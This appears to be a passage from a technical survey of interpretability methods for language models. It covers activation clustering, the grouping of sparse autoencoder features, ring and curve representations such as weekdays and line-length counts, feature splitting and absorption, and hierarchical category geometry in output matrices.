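Gemma-2-2B-it is the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B. At p = 2 the two columns differ by a factor of 2.5, so the same percentile does not give the same level of detail in another layer or model.

The stopping rule doesn't guarantee that the list of regions is complete. If a category makes up one token in 100,000, there is an 85 per cent chance that a batch of 16,384 tokens contains none of it, and the stream may well end before the category appears. Batches of short texts contain fewer tokens, so an early stop is more likely.

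The regions also depend on the order in which the points are processed. With a threshold of 1.2 and the six points in alphabetical order, A becomes an exemplar and B and C join it. D then becomes a second exemplar, and E and F join it. If B comes first instead, A joins B, but C is 1.41 away from B and starts its own region. Rumbelow found that large regions whose members are very similar are the most likely to reappear when the order changes.

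All of Rumbelow's tests used models of 2 billion parameters or more: Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The method should take less compute on GPT-2 or Pythia, though researchers would again have to leave out the first token of each input.

### Learned codebooks

Another approach trains a small network to do the grouping. In *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu, Garg and colleagues (2026) describe a method they call VQLC, which keeps a codebook of K vectors, each standing for a cluster. An encoder turns an activation h into a vector z, the method replaces z with the nearest codebook vector e, and a decoder tries to rebuild h from e alone. The training loss is

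L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖z − e‖²

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation. The second term, with β = 0.25, keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook vector it gets. Training adjusts only the encoder and decoder to reduce L. Each codebook vector instead follows a moving average of the outputs assigned to it.

This is close to k-means. If the encoder and decoder passed vectors through unchanged, ĥ would equal e and the first term would be the quantity that k-means minimises. Unlike k-means, VQLC can reshape the space before grouping, so that the clusters keep whatever helps most in rebuilding the activations. It therefore groups encoder outputs, and two activations in the same cluster need not be especially close in the residual stream.

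Codebook vectors often go unused because they start far from the data, are never assigned an activation and so never move. VQLC reduces this risk by using encoder outputs that are far apart as its starting vectors. If a vector still goes unused for about 100 training steps, VQLC moves it to one of the encoder outputs that fit their current vectors worst.

*Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models* (Garg, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduces CLVQ-VAE, which takes activations from a lower layer and trains a decoder to produce those of a higher one, for instance layer 32 from layer 28 of Llama-2-7B. This is meant to keep information that the residual stream merely carries between layers from taking up several clusters. The codebook starts from k-means centroids. During training, CLVQ-VAE picks at random among the five nearest codebook vectors, with closer ones more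 likely, which keeps more of the codebook in use.

The decoder in CLVQ-VAE is a six-layer transformer that also receives the encoder's outputs from before the codebook step. Garg and colleagues included these outputs so that the codebook could mainly capture higher-level concepts while the details reached the decoder directly. This makes the clusters harder to interpret, because the decoder can get information about the activation without going through the codebook. A good reconstruction is therefore not evidence that the clusters contain what the higher layer needs.

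### Comparisons on GPT-style models

The most direct comparisons on GPT-style models used Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, with film reviews, online comments and news articles. Researchers compared both VQLC and CLVQ-VAE with LACOAT, a method from *Latent Concept-based Explanation of NLP Models* (Yu, Dalvi and colleagues, 2024). LACOAT uses Ward clustering in the same way as Dalvi and colleagues. In each case, the main test was how much a prediction changed after the researchers removed the relevant cluster's direction from an activation.

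VQLC produced the largest change in five of the six combinations of model and dataset, but in two of those five its lead over Ward clustering was 0.002 or less. K-means did worse than Ward clustering on all three datasets with Llama and about equally well with Qwen. CLVQ-VAE did worse than Ward clustering on all three datasets with Llama but better on all three with Qwen, though only slightly better on news. A simpler codebook that used one layer did better than CLVQ-VAE on two datasets with Llama and on one with Qwen.

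Yu and colleagues also asked three language models to rank the clusters by how well they explained a prediction. With Qwen, VQLC came first on every dataset by a small margin. With Llama, Ward clustering came first on two and k-means on the third.

The best clustering algorithm depends on the model and the test. K-means was better than Ward clustering at matching parts of speech in BERT but worse at changing predictions in Llama. The methods' developers, who belong to overlapping groups, ran these comparisons on classification tasks in models with at least 3 billion parameters. The results therefore give little reason to expect any particular ranking in Pythia-70M or GPT-2 small.

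The methods differ more clearly in time and memory. On activations from Qwen, LACOAT took 3.5 hours to cluster 100,000 and ran out of memory beyond 200,000. VQLC clustered 500,000 in about nine minutes with 2.5 GB, and k-means took about seven minutes with 17.5 GB. VQLC uses less memory because it processes the data in small batches. Versions of k-means can do this too, so memory alone is not a strong reason to train a codebook. For a small model, k-means is a sensible default, ideally with a second algorithm to check which clusters depend on the choice of algorithm.

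### How many clusters?

The textbook way to choose K is to plot J against K and look for an elbow, the point after which adding clusters lowers J only slightly. For the six points, the lowest possible J is 50.67 with one cluster, 2.67 with two, 1.83 with three and 1 with four, so the elbow is at two. J keeps falling until every point has its own cluster, so a lower J is not evidence for a larger K.

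Researchers choose the number of clusters, so it doesn't measure how many concepts the model has. Dalvi and colleagues tried to choose it for BERT with the elbow method and the silhouette score, which compares each point's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster. Neither gave reliable answers. They settled on 1,000 clusters to avoid having many with more than 1,000 tokens or many with fewer than five different words. Hawasly and colleagues later used 600 because Dalvi and colleagues had found 600 to 1,000 satisfactory. LACOAT used 400 or 600 depending on the dataset, and Yu and colleagues used 400 for VQLC after also trying 200 and 800.

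A codebook that is too large leaves some vectors unused. Garg and colleagues measured this with perplexity, the number of equally used vectors that would give the same spread of assignments. On film reviews in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, codebooks of 50, 400 and 1,200 vectors had perplexities of 30, 139 and 185 respectively. Tripling the codebook from 400 vectors therefore raised the number in effective use by only a third. Training can leave vectors unused even when the data would support more clusters, so perplexity is not a reliable count of RoBERTa's concepts.

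Exemplar partitioning requires choosing a distance threshold instead of K. One option is to look for a range of thresholds over which the number of regions stays the same. For the six points, any threshold from 1.42 to just under 5 gives two regions, whatever order the points arrive in. A plot of the number of regions against distance shows such a plateau, but a plot against percentiles of the pairwise distances hides it, because percentiles skip any range that contains none of those distances.

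The right K also depends on how rare the groups of interest are. In the earlier example, the 100,000 activations include about 20 weekday names. Separating these 20 from a large cluster whose centre is a distance d away reduces J by about 20d², by the formula for Ward's criterion. Splitting a cluster of 2,000 into two halves whose centres are only d/5 apart reduces J by 500 × (d/5)², which is also 20d². K-means therefore tends to divide big, diffuse clusters many times before it isolates a small, distinct one. If no weekday cluster appears at K = 100, the model may still represent weekdays, so K = 500 and K = 2,000 are worth trying. However, a claim that holds at only one value of K is suspect.

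### One activation, one cluster

LACOAT uses the example of "trump", which can be a verb, a family name or part of the name of a tower. Clustering activations handles this well because each occurrence has its own vector and can join a different cluster. It works less well when one occurrence has several properties at once. Dalvi and colleagues describe a possible cluster of German footballers' first names at the start of sentences, which they would label by nationality, sport, type of name and position in the sentence. The cluster contains only the combination, so it can't show whether the model represents any of the four properties separately.

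Suppose the activation at a colour word is the sum of three orthogonal parts: a large one for the colour, a smaller one for the language of the text and a still smaller one for the word's grammatical role. Two occurrences of different colours are then further apart than two that differ only in language. With few clusters, each cluster holds one colour in both French and English. With more clusters, each colour splits by language and later by role, but there is never a cluster for French across all colours. Separating every combination of ten colours, two languages and four roles takes 80 clusters, although 16 vectors, one for each colour, language and role, would describe them all.

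Rumbelow saw this in a small experiment with Gemma-2-2B. Each input was a number, a colour in brackets and a final colour, such as "40 (blue) red", and the recorded activation came from the last token. A coarse threshold gave three regions, one for each final colour. A finer one gave six, one for each ordered pair of colours. In a variant where yellow appeared only in brackets, it split the regions for red and blue in two but never got a region of its own.

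Looking beyond the nearest cluster recovers some of what is lost. In the coarse version of the experiment, the second-nearest cluster always corresponded to the colour in brackets. However, an activation's being near two clusters does not establish that it is the sum of two parts, and distances alone do not show how large each part would be.

Rumbelow also measured how much information is kept when each activation of Gemma-2-2B is replaced by the number of its region. Classifiers predicted properties of a text, such as its topic or language, from the share of its tokens in each region. With 203 regions they reached 82 per cent of the accuracy of classifiers that used the average activation, and with 20,295 regions they reached 90.5 per cent. These figures probably overstate how well the regions describe single tokens, because a text has many tokens and a property that is missing from the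 region of one may show up in the regions of others.

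## Grouping feature directions learned by sparse autoencoders

Clustering whole activations can require a separate cluster for every combination of properties such as colour, language and grammatical role. Grouping the directions that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns can avoid this, because one activation may combine several directions.

### More properties than dimensions

GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, so at most 768 directions can be at right angles to one another. Text probably has many more properties than that which help to predict the next token. According to the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and others proposed in 2022, models store the extra properties along directions that overlap a little. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, put the hypothesis roughly like this:

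x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ, with |vᵢ · vⱼ| ≤ δ for every pair

Here x is an activation, each v is a direction of length 1, δ is a small number, and m is much larger than the model's width. Most of the strengths f are zero on any given token.

For example, a plane can represent three properties with unit vectors 120 degrees apart, so that each pair has a cosine of −0.5. If only the first property is present, with strength 1, the dot products of the activation with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting the negative values to zero gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If the first two properties are both present with strength 1, their dot products are each 0.5 instead of 1. Superposition therefore works best when few properties occur at once. Hundreds of dimensions have room for many more directions with much less overlap.

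If the hypothesis is right, PCA can't recover all the directions, because it returns at most one component per dimension and its components are all at right angles to each other.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

An SAE has an encoder, which turns an activation x into a list f of m strengths, and a decoder, which rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

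Each d is a column of the decoder matrix and gives the direction of one feature. Training usually keeps its length at 1. The function σ removes negative values, and together with the training loss it leaves most strengths at zero. The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and S(f) penalizes using many features at once. A larger λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

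In the L1 variant, σ is the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero, and S(f) is the sum of the strengths. This penalty also lowers the strengths of the features that stay active. Suppose an activation consists only of a component of size a along one feature's direction. The loss is then (a − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = a − λ/2. The feature's strength is therefore λ/2 too low, and it is zero if a is less than λ/2.

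The TopK variant keeps the k largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. It needs no sparsity penalty, so it avoids this weakening, though training often includes an extra term to revive features that have stopped firing. Its drawback is that k is the same for every token, however simple or complicated the context.

Most work on GPT-2 small uses a set of SAEs that Joseph Bloom trained on the residual stream at all twelve layers. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that each has 24,576 features, 32 times the model's width. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) presents its own SAEs for the same model and reports that most of their features seemed interpretable. One was active inside nested quotation marks and raised the probability of tokens that close them.

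That judgement was informal, and SAE features have other weaknesses as evidence. They miss whatever part of the activations the SAE fails to reconstruct. An SAE trained on an untrained model may have features that look meaningful. Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can produce a partly different set of features.

### Grouping by direction

The quickest way to group features is by the cosine similarity of their decoder vectors, which requires only the decoder matrix and no text. *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters of the SAE Decoder Matrix* (2024), an informal report, tried this on Bloom's SAEs. It ran HDBSCAN on the decoder vectors with a minimum cluster size of three, and used UMAP only to plot the results.

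HDBSCAN classed most features as noise, leaving them out of any cluster. In layer 4, the best case, it clustered about 35 per cent of them, or roughly 8,600 features. In every layer of Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, it classed more than 90 per cent as noise.

Some of the clusters are easy to name, such as one in layer 0 with 17 features for compass directions: four for north, four for south, three for east, five for west and one for northeast. Separate features respond to forms such as "northern" and "North". Bloom's SAEs read the residual stream before each layer, so "layer 0" contains only the token's embedding and its position vector. The cluster therefore shows that these words have similar embeddings, but not what the model does with them in context. The number of features is also a poor measure of the number of concepts, since a person would probably see four or five concepts here, or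 just one.

A cluster in layer 8 is harder to judge. GPT-4o mini described some of its 11 features as responding to recipes and others to punctuation or numerical values, but described the whole cluster as being about cooking. The team took this as evidence that clusters are easier to interpret than single features. That may be right, because a feature for commas in recipes looks like a punctuation feature out of context. But a model that reads all the examples together may find a theme that only some of the features share. The team picked out a few striking clusters and did not report what share of all clusters made sense.

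### Grouping by co-occurrence

Features can also belong together because they are often active on the same token. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom looked for such groups in GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B during a research programme in summer 2024. For GPT-2 small, they counted how often each pair of features was active together in about two million tokens, ignoring strengths below 1.5. They then divided by the number of tokens on which at least one of the two was active:

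J(i, j) = (tokens with both i and j) / (tokens with i or j or both)

This ratio, the Jaccard similarity (J), stops very common features from linking everything together. If feature A is active on 100 tokens and feature B on 10,000 that include all of A's, J is 0.01. Two features that are each active on 100 tokens and share 50 have a J of 50/150, or 0.33. Clarke and colleagues linked each pair of features with weight J, then removed the weakest links until no connected group had more than 200 features. They used the remaining connected groups as clusters.

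Most features were not grouped with any others. The clusters became smaller as the dictionaries grew, so their number and size depend partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

The two methods can give different groups. Features for "Monday" and "Tuesday" may point in similar directions, but they won't be active on the same token, so co-occurrence alone gives no reason to link them. Clarke and colleagues did find a weekday cluster in layer 0 of GPT-2 small. Seven of its features each responded to one day, and an eighth linked them because it was also active when the token had no space before it, as in "Monday" at the start of a line. Together, the eight features describe 14 kinds of token, seven days with and without a space. Seen without the other seven, the eighth looked like a second feature for Tuesday.

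Some clusters contain features for different degrees on one scale. In Gemma-2-2B, one feature responded to "some of" and another to "all of", and both were active on phrases in between. The "some of" feature responded more strongly to "many of", and the "all of" feature to "almost all of". If we counted each feature as a separate concept, we would count two here and miss the scale that connects them.

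A third approach groups features by their written descriptions rather than by direction or co-occurrence. In *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026) had GPT-5 mini write a short description of each of 36,864 features from SmolLM2, then grouped the descriptions by meaning. Their SAE used activations from MLPs rather than the residual stream. This is a convenient way to browse a large dictionary, but two features can have similar descriptions even if they point in unrelated directions and are never active together.

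### Rings of days, months and years

Engels and colleagues argued that some properties need two or more inseparable dimensions, which single directions would miss, and they clustered decoder vectors to look for such properties. For example, the two coordinates of a point on a circle centered on the origin can't be separated, because when one is at its maximum, the other must be zero. Latitude and longitude can be separated if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Engels and colleagues called a group of dimensions irreducible if no rotation or shift divides it into parts that are either statistically independent or never active together.

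An SAE could represent a circle with features for its two axes, but most points would need both to be active. Placing several features around the circle and using one or two at a time gives a lower sparsity penalty. Neighbouring features have similar directions, so clustering by cosine similarity can group the whole ring. If seven directions are evenly spaced in a plane, neighbours are 51 degrees apart and have a cosine of 0.62. Directions three steps apart have a cosine of −0.90, but they can still join the same cluster through the neighbours between them.

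Engels and colleagues applied this to Bloom's SAEs in three steps:

1. They divided the decoder vectors into 1,000 clusters by cosine similarity.
2. For each cluster, they rebuilt the activations with only that cluster's features and set all others to zero.
3. They used PCA to look at the rebuilt points, and scored how hard it was to separate the dimensions.

In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, they found one cluster each for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In each cluster, the points lay around a circle in calendar order. The circle usually appeared in the second and third principal components, because the first measured how strongly the features were active. By the main score, the days ranked 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th out of 1,000. Combining the same measurements differently put the months 105th, so the score alone would not have been a reliable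 way to find these clusters.

Other work provides some support. The HDBSCAN team found a layer 5 cluster with features for the days of the week and one for "Yesterday", and a PCA plot of the cluster also showed a ring. Clarke and colleagues saw the days in a ring in layer 0. But these studies all used the same collection of SAEs, so they don't show that newly trained SAEs would give the same result.

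*Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* looked for the rings by scoring 1,000 clusters on how clearly their points formed a loop, but found no cluster of weekdays or months. The author suspected that a million tokens were too few, or that a pre-trained SAE was unsuitable. The second explanation is weak, because Engels and colleagues also used pre-trained SAEs for GPT-2. One of the best-scoring clusters contained mainly the beginnings of documents, which suggests that the sample still included first tokens.

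A model may also have a ring in calendar order but be unable to calculate with it. Engels and colleagues asked GPT-2 questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, and it got 8 of 49 right. Guessing at random among the seven days would get 7 right on average.

### When clusters are pieces of a curve

K-means returns clusters even when nothing in the data separates them. Suppose 700 points are spread evenly around a circle. K-means with K = 7 divides them into seven arcs of about 51 degrees, and with K = 10 into ten arcs of 36 degrees. Each arc looks like a reasonable cluster because its points are close together and far from the opposite side of the circle. But neighboring points on either side of a border are closer to each other than the two ends of one arc are, and a new random start moves the borders.

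*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tested several SAE variants, including L1-type and TopK ones, on a circle and a helix. Each feature responded only to a short stretch of the curve. The paper also examined clusters of decoder vectors, one per feature, from GPT-2. Among clusters of more than three vectors, the median cluster had 2.18 features for each dimension needed to capture 80 per cent of its variance. Many clusters therefore have most of their variance in fewer dimensions than they have features.

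The clearest case comes from Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how it decides where to break lines in text of a fixed width. To do this, the model must track how many characters the current line already contains. Gurnee and colleagues found ten features that respond to this number. One was active between about 35 and 55 characters and another between about 45 and 65. At most counts, two were active at once.

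They also averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95 per cent of their variance. Rebuilding the averages from the ten features alone gave nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions. When they removed the six dimensions in an early layer, predictions became much worse only where the next token was a line break.

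This part of the model represents a single quantity, the character count, though clustering might suggest ten categories, such as "about 45 characters into the line". The number of features depends on how finely the dictionary divides the curve, so counting features or clusters would overstate the number of concepts.

For weekdays, however, the evidence is against a continuous representation of time. Engels and colleagues noticed that the days in GPT-2 sat at the corners of a heptagon with nothing between them. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, "very early on Monday" moved the activation towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" towards Tuesday, so they suggested that the ring could represent time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B. Stating the hour moved the activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, while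 neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved them about as far.

Gupta and colleagues then checked whether any days in ordinary web text fell between the seven points. At first the activations seemed to fill the gaps, because the typical scatter within one day was 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. To remove the effect of context, they replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven versions. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii, leaving seven distinct clusters.

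They also moved activations around the ring in an early layer of the model, and found that later layers changed little when the activation was near a day and quickly when it was between days. GPT-2 XL showed this pattern too, mostly for movements along the ring. Part of the effect came from the output scores of the weekday names. Gupta and colleagues also caution that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of a distinct state. The evidence from ordinary text does not assume that it is.

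Weekdays and character counts can both look like smooth curves on a PCA plot, so the plot isn't enough to determine how many categories there are. That requires checking where activations fall for inputs with values in between, such as a line with 50 characters or a time late on Monday. If they fill the gap, the clusters are pieces of one quantity. If they stay near the existing points, the case for separate categories is stronger.

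### Splitting and absorption

Training a larger dictionary on the same activations often splits a broad feature into several narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. In one early example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three features, one each for letters, digits and encoded plain text. The number of features depends on the dictionary's level of detail as well as the model's contents, so the two extra features don't show that the larger dictionary found two new concepts in the model.

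Feature absorption, which Chanin and colleagues described in 2024, creates gaps in a feature that otherwise seems clear. Suppose one direction represents "day of the week" and another, at right angles to it, represents what is specific to Monday. An activation for "Monday" contains both with strength 1. If an L1 autoencoder uses two features to reconstruct it, the penalty is 2λ. A single feature halfway between the two directions, with strength √2, gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The Monday feature then absorbs the general one, and the "day of the week" feature does not activate on Monday.

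A researcher who looked only at the general feature for days might conclude that the model doesn't treat Monday as a day. Clarke and colleagues found a possible case of this problem in layer 0 of Gemma-2-2B, where a cluster responded to number words from "two" to "ten" but not to "one". They trained a classifier to find the direction that best separated number words from other tokens. A feature for "one" was closer to that direction than the features in the cluster were, but it was rarely active alongside other number features, so clustering by co-occurrence left it out.

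Absorption can thus make a category look too small, and splitting can make it look like several. Grouping by direction may partly correct these errors, because the absorbed Monday feature still contains part of the general direction. In the example, its cosine with the "day of the week" feature is 0.71, so clustering with a threshold of 0.8 would still separate the two.

### Larger dictionaries do not settle the matter

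Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a large enough dictionary would reach the model's true units and stop splitting them, giving a complete list of features that couldn't be divided further. They used eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

To check whether a smaller dictionary was complete, Leask and colleagues added features to it from a larger one, one at a time. Adding a feature whose cosine similarity to every feature in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7 usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the feature must have carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. Features with closer matches tended to increase the error because they duplicated something already there. The researchers could avoid this increase by removing the matching features from the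 smaller dictionary when they added the new ones. The smaller dictionaries had therefore missed some things entirely and described others too broadly.

The larger dictionaries had a different problem. Some of their features closely matched several features in a smaller dictionary, which suggests that they combined those features. Leask and colleagues give the example of a blue square. Representing it takes two active features if "blue" and "square" are separate, but only one if they are combined, so the sparsity penalty favours the combined feature. A larger dictionary can therefore bring back the combined categories that decomposition was supposed to separate.

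Leask and colleagues took such features apart by training a second SAE on the decoder vectors of the first. It rebuilt a feature for "Einstein" from directions that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". Many of these directions resembled features in the smaller dictionaries.

Leask and colleagues are unsure whether a unique set of basic units exists, and advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one to suit the task. A statement such as "GPT-2 small has 5,000 concepts" therefore means little without the dictionary size and grouping method. A more modest claim, such as "the weekday features form a group", is easier to test because one can look for the same group in all eight dictionaries.

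## Arranging clusters into an ontology

An ontology connects clusters, for example by placing birds and mammals under a parent category of animals. A child category inherits its parent's properties, so if mammals have backbones, dogs do too. Siblings, the children of one parent, usually exclude one another, so nothing is both a bird and a mammal. This holds only if a single principle divides them; "pet" and "mammal" are both kinds of animal, but a dog can be both because the two categories are based on different principles.

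A tree of clusters meets some of these conditions automatically, because the algorithm ensures that every member of a child cluster also belongs to the parent cluster and that no activation belongs to two siblings. To claim an ontology, a researcher also has to show that the parent cluster has a recognisable property of its own, that all its children share it, and that the children differ in some further respect.

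### Any data will give a tree

Agglomerative clustering makes n − 1 mergers on any n points, so it builds a tree even from random numbers. Given four random numbers between 0 and 1, such as 0.10, 0.35, 0.72 and 0.90, it merges 0.72 with 0.90, then 0.10 with 0.35, and then joins the two pairs. The tree's two branches could be labelled "low" and "high", though nothing in the data separates low numbers from high ones.

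The heights at which branches merge are slightly more informative. Random points that vary equally in hundreds of dimensions are all about equally far apart, so their branches merge at similar heights. But a single smooth cloud that is much longer in one direction than in others gives a tree with a deep first split, as two separate clusters would. Activations have this shape even after centring, so a deep split is weak evidence of two categories.

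### Merging, splitting and linking

Merging starts from the smallest groups, so the top of the tree depends on thousands of earlier merges. Splitting starts from the whole sample, usually by running k-means with K = 2 and then repeating it on each resulting cluster. The top of the tree is more dependable because it is built first, but every category that is split has exactly two children. If a category has three natural subdivisions, the first split must put two of them together or cut through one.

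In 2026 a researcher built such a tree for a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from about 25 million layer-20 activations, excluding first tokens. The researcher ran k-means on a sample of one million, centred and scaled to unit length, to get 64 clusters, then split every cluster in two, five times over, to get 2,048. One cluster of nouns split into physical things and social or abstract ones. In the next round, the physical things split into objects and spaces, and the others into concepts and groups. The verb cluster did not divide sensibly, because "is", "was", "are" and "be" appeared on both sides of its first split. Other splits also put the same tokens on both sides, or a branch narrowed to a single word. One branch had separate clusters for "in" after a verb, "in" in medical texts and "in" at the start of a sentence, which are contexts for one word rather than kinds of thing.

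A language model acting as judge could tell 20 examples from one cluster apart from 20 examples from different clusters about 97 per cent of the time. It did almost as well with the 64 clusters as with the 2,048. However, the examples were those nearest each cluster's centre, and the test didn't cover whether a child cluster belonged under its parent. The noun branch is therefore a promising example from one person's reading, and nobody has counted how many branches look like it.

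Another method adds one dimension at a time. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) grouped words from a simplified version of TinyStories by whether they lay on the positive or negative side of the most important dimensions, increasing from one dimension to five. Words on the positive side of the first two dimensions were verbs, and further dimensions subdivided them. The nesting is again automatic, because each new dimension can only subdivide existing groups, but the match between the broad groups and grammar is informative.

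With sparse autoencoders, one can link each feature in a small dictionary to the features in a larger dictionary that point in similar directions. The linked features should be its children, since features tend to split into more specific ones as the dictionary grows. If the link means "is a kind of", the parent should be active nearly whenever the child is, while the child should be active on only some of the parent's tokens. Absorption breaks this rule, since the general weekday feature may be inactive on "Monday". The result may also not be a tree, because a combined feature such as Leask and colleagues' blue square would have two parents.

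### Categories as vectors

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) derived a testable prediction about parent and child concepts. They worked with the rows of the output matrix. Each row is the vector for one token, and its dot product with the final activation is that token's score. They first whitened these vectors by centring them and rescaling the space so that they vary equally in all directions.

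Adding a vector for "animal" to the final activation should make animal words more probable without favouring dogs over sparrows. A vector that favoured dogs would be a mixture of "animal" and "dog". The ratio of two tokens' probabilities depends only on the difference between their scores, so all animal words must have the same dot product with the animal vector. With a suitable origin, all other words have a dot product of 0 with it. Park and colleagues chose the vector's length so that its square equals the dot product for animal words.

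Two dimensions are enough for an example. Let the token vectors be

dog = (1, 1), sparrow = (1, −1), oak = (0, 0)

The category vectors are then

animal = (1, 0), mammal = (1, 1), bird = (1, −1)

Adding the animal vector raises the scores of "dog" and "sparrow" by 1 each and leaves "oak" alone. The mammal vector is the animal vector plus (0, 1), and this extra part is at right angles to the animal vector. The difference between bird and mammal, (0, −2), is at right angles to it too. In general,

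parent · (child − parent) = 0

This is a geometric form of inheritance: a child's vector contains the whole of its parent's and adds something independent.

To test this on Gemma-2B, Park and colleagues took categories from WordNet, a database that links sets of English synonyms by "is a kind of". Each category included all the words at or below it in WordNet, with their plurals, verb tenses and capitalised forms. They kept the 593 noun and 364 verb categories with at least 50 words in Gemma's vocabulary. For each category, they used 70 per cent of the words to estimate a vector along which members had nearly equal values, separate from those of other words. The theory predicts a value of 1 for members and 0 for other words, after scaling. The remaining 30 per cent of the members came out near 1 and random words near 0. When they shuffled the token vectors among the words, the remaining members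 also fell to about 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and the difference between the child's and parent's vectors was close to 0, as predicted. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

They also added the direction from plant to animal to the final activation. This shifted the score difference between plant and animal words by 5.1 on average, while the difference between mammal and reptile words moved by only −0.06. The shift is a dot product of the added direction with the token vectors, so it is the same for any input text. It therefore confirms the geometry of the output matrix but is not evidence about how earlier layers represent animals.

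### Is the right angle trivial?

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that whitening and high dimensionality would produce these right angles anyway. If the model had at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening could put all token vectors at right angles to one another, and the prediction would then hold for any invented hierarchy. For example, call the tokens a, b and c "bleggs" and make a the only member of a subcategory, "lants". The category vectors are

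blegg = (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), lant = (1, 0, 0)

Their difference is (⅔, −⅓, −⅓), and its dot product with blegg is 0, even though "blegg" is a meaningless category. Gemma-2B has far more tokens than its 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make all the token vectors perpendicular. But random directions in 2,048 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, with a typical cosine of about 1/√2048, or 0.02. Plots for categories of unrelated words, such as "toaster" and "penguin", looked much like the plots for animals, and so did plots from random output matrices. Even "joy" words appeared perpendicular to "sadness".

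A member of Park's team replied in the comments on an earlier version of the critique, *the geometry of feelings and nonsense in large language*. The joy plot had not used an estimated vector for joy. When one was used, the cosine between the sadness vector and the difference of the sadness and joy vectors was 0.68, which is far from a right angle. The team also added two comparisons to the paper.

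One comparison paired each child vector c with a random parent vector p, and the cosine between c − p and p was far from 0, as expected if unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. If c and p are unrelated and have the same length, c · p is about 0, so (c − p) · p is about −‖p‖² and the cosine is about −0.71. A cosine near 0 requires the child's vector to contain the parent's as a component, so high dimensionality alone does not explain it.

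In the other comparison, the team shuffled the token vectors but kept the categories' word lists, so every child's words were still among its parent's. The right angle remained, as it does for bleggs, so sharing words is enough to produce it. The team then estimated each vector from its own random 70 per cent of the words, so that parent and child no longer used matching samples. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but moved to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones. A short calculation gives a similar value, −0.24, for separate 70 per cent samples if all token vectors are perpendicular and of equal length and a child has half its parent's words. The real words in a category must therefore have something in common beyond being on the same list.

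This answers the objection that the result is trivial, but not the question of where the structure comes from. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, started from the observation that words closer together in WordNet occur near each other in text more often. For a tree of organisms, they fitted the average strength of this association with

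f(d) = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d)

where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree. "Bird" and "fish" are two steps apart, through "animal", and get 0.166. "Bird" and "tree" are four steps apart and get 0.014. Nava and Wyart proved that, in a regular binary tree, any association that is positive and falls with distance makes the strongest dimensions separate broad branches before narrow ones. In their example, the second dimension divides animals from plants, and the next two divide birds from fish and flowers from trees.

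The same order appears in word2vec, an older method that learns word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma-2B's output matrix. In vectors made from the fitted curve alone, with no language model, parent vectors were also nearly perpendicular to the parts their children add. The geometry is real, but a system that has learned only which words appear together would have it too, so it does not show that the model reasons from "dog" to "mammal" to "animal".

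### Smaller models and inner layers

There seems to be no published test of Park's prediction on GPT-2 or Pythia. Whitening works the same way in these models, but random directions are farther from perpendicular in a narrow model. Their typical cosine is 0.04 at GPT-2 small's width and 0.09 at Pythia-14M's. The vocabularies also contain few whole words, so many categories could have fewer than 50 members.

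He, Shen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Learning to Read Out*, which studies the output matrices of Pythia-160M, Pythia-1B and two larger models. They trained a classifier for each of 35 broad WordNet categories, such as nouns for animals, using two-thirds of the tokens. In the Pythia models, the categories became recognisable in the remaining tokens between 0.4 and 1.1 per cent of the way through the language models' training. This supports only a flat list of categories, because the classifiers never had to relate a parent category to a child.

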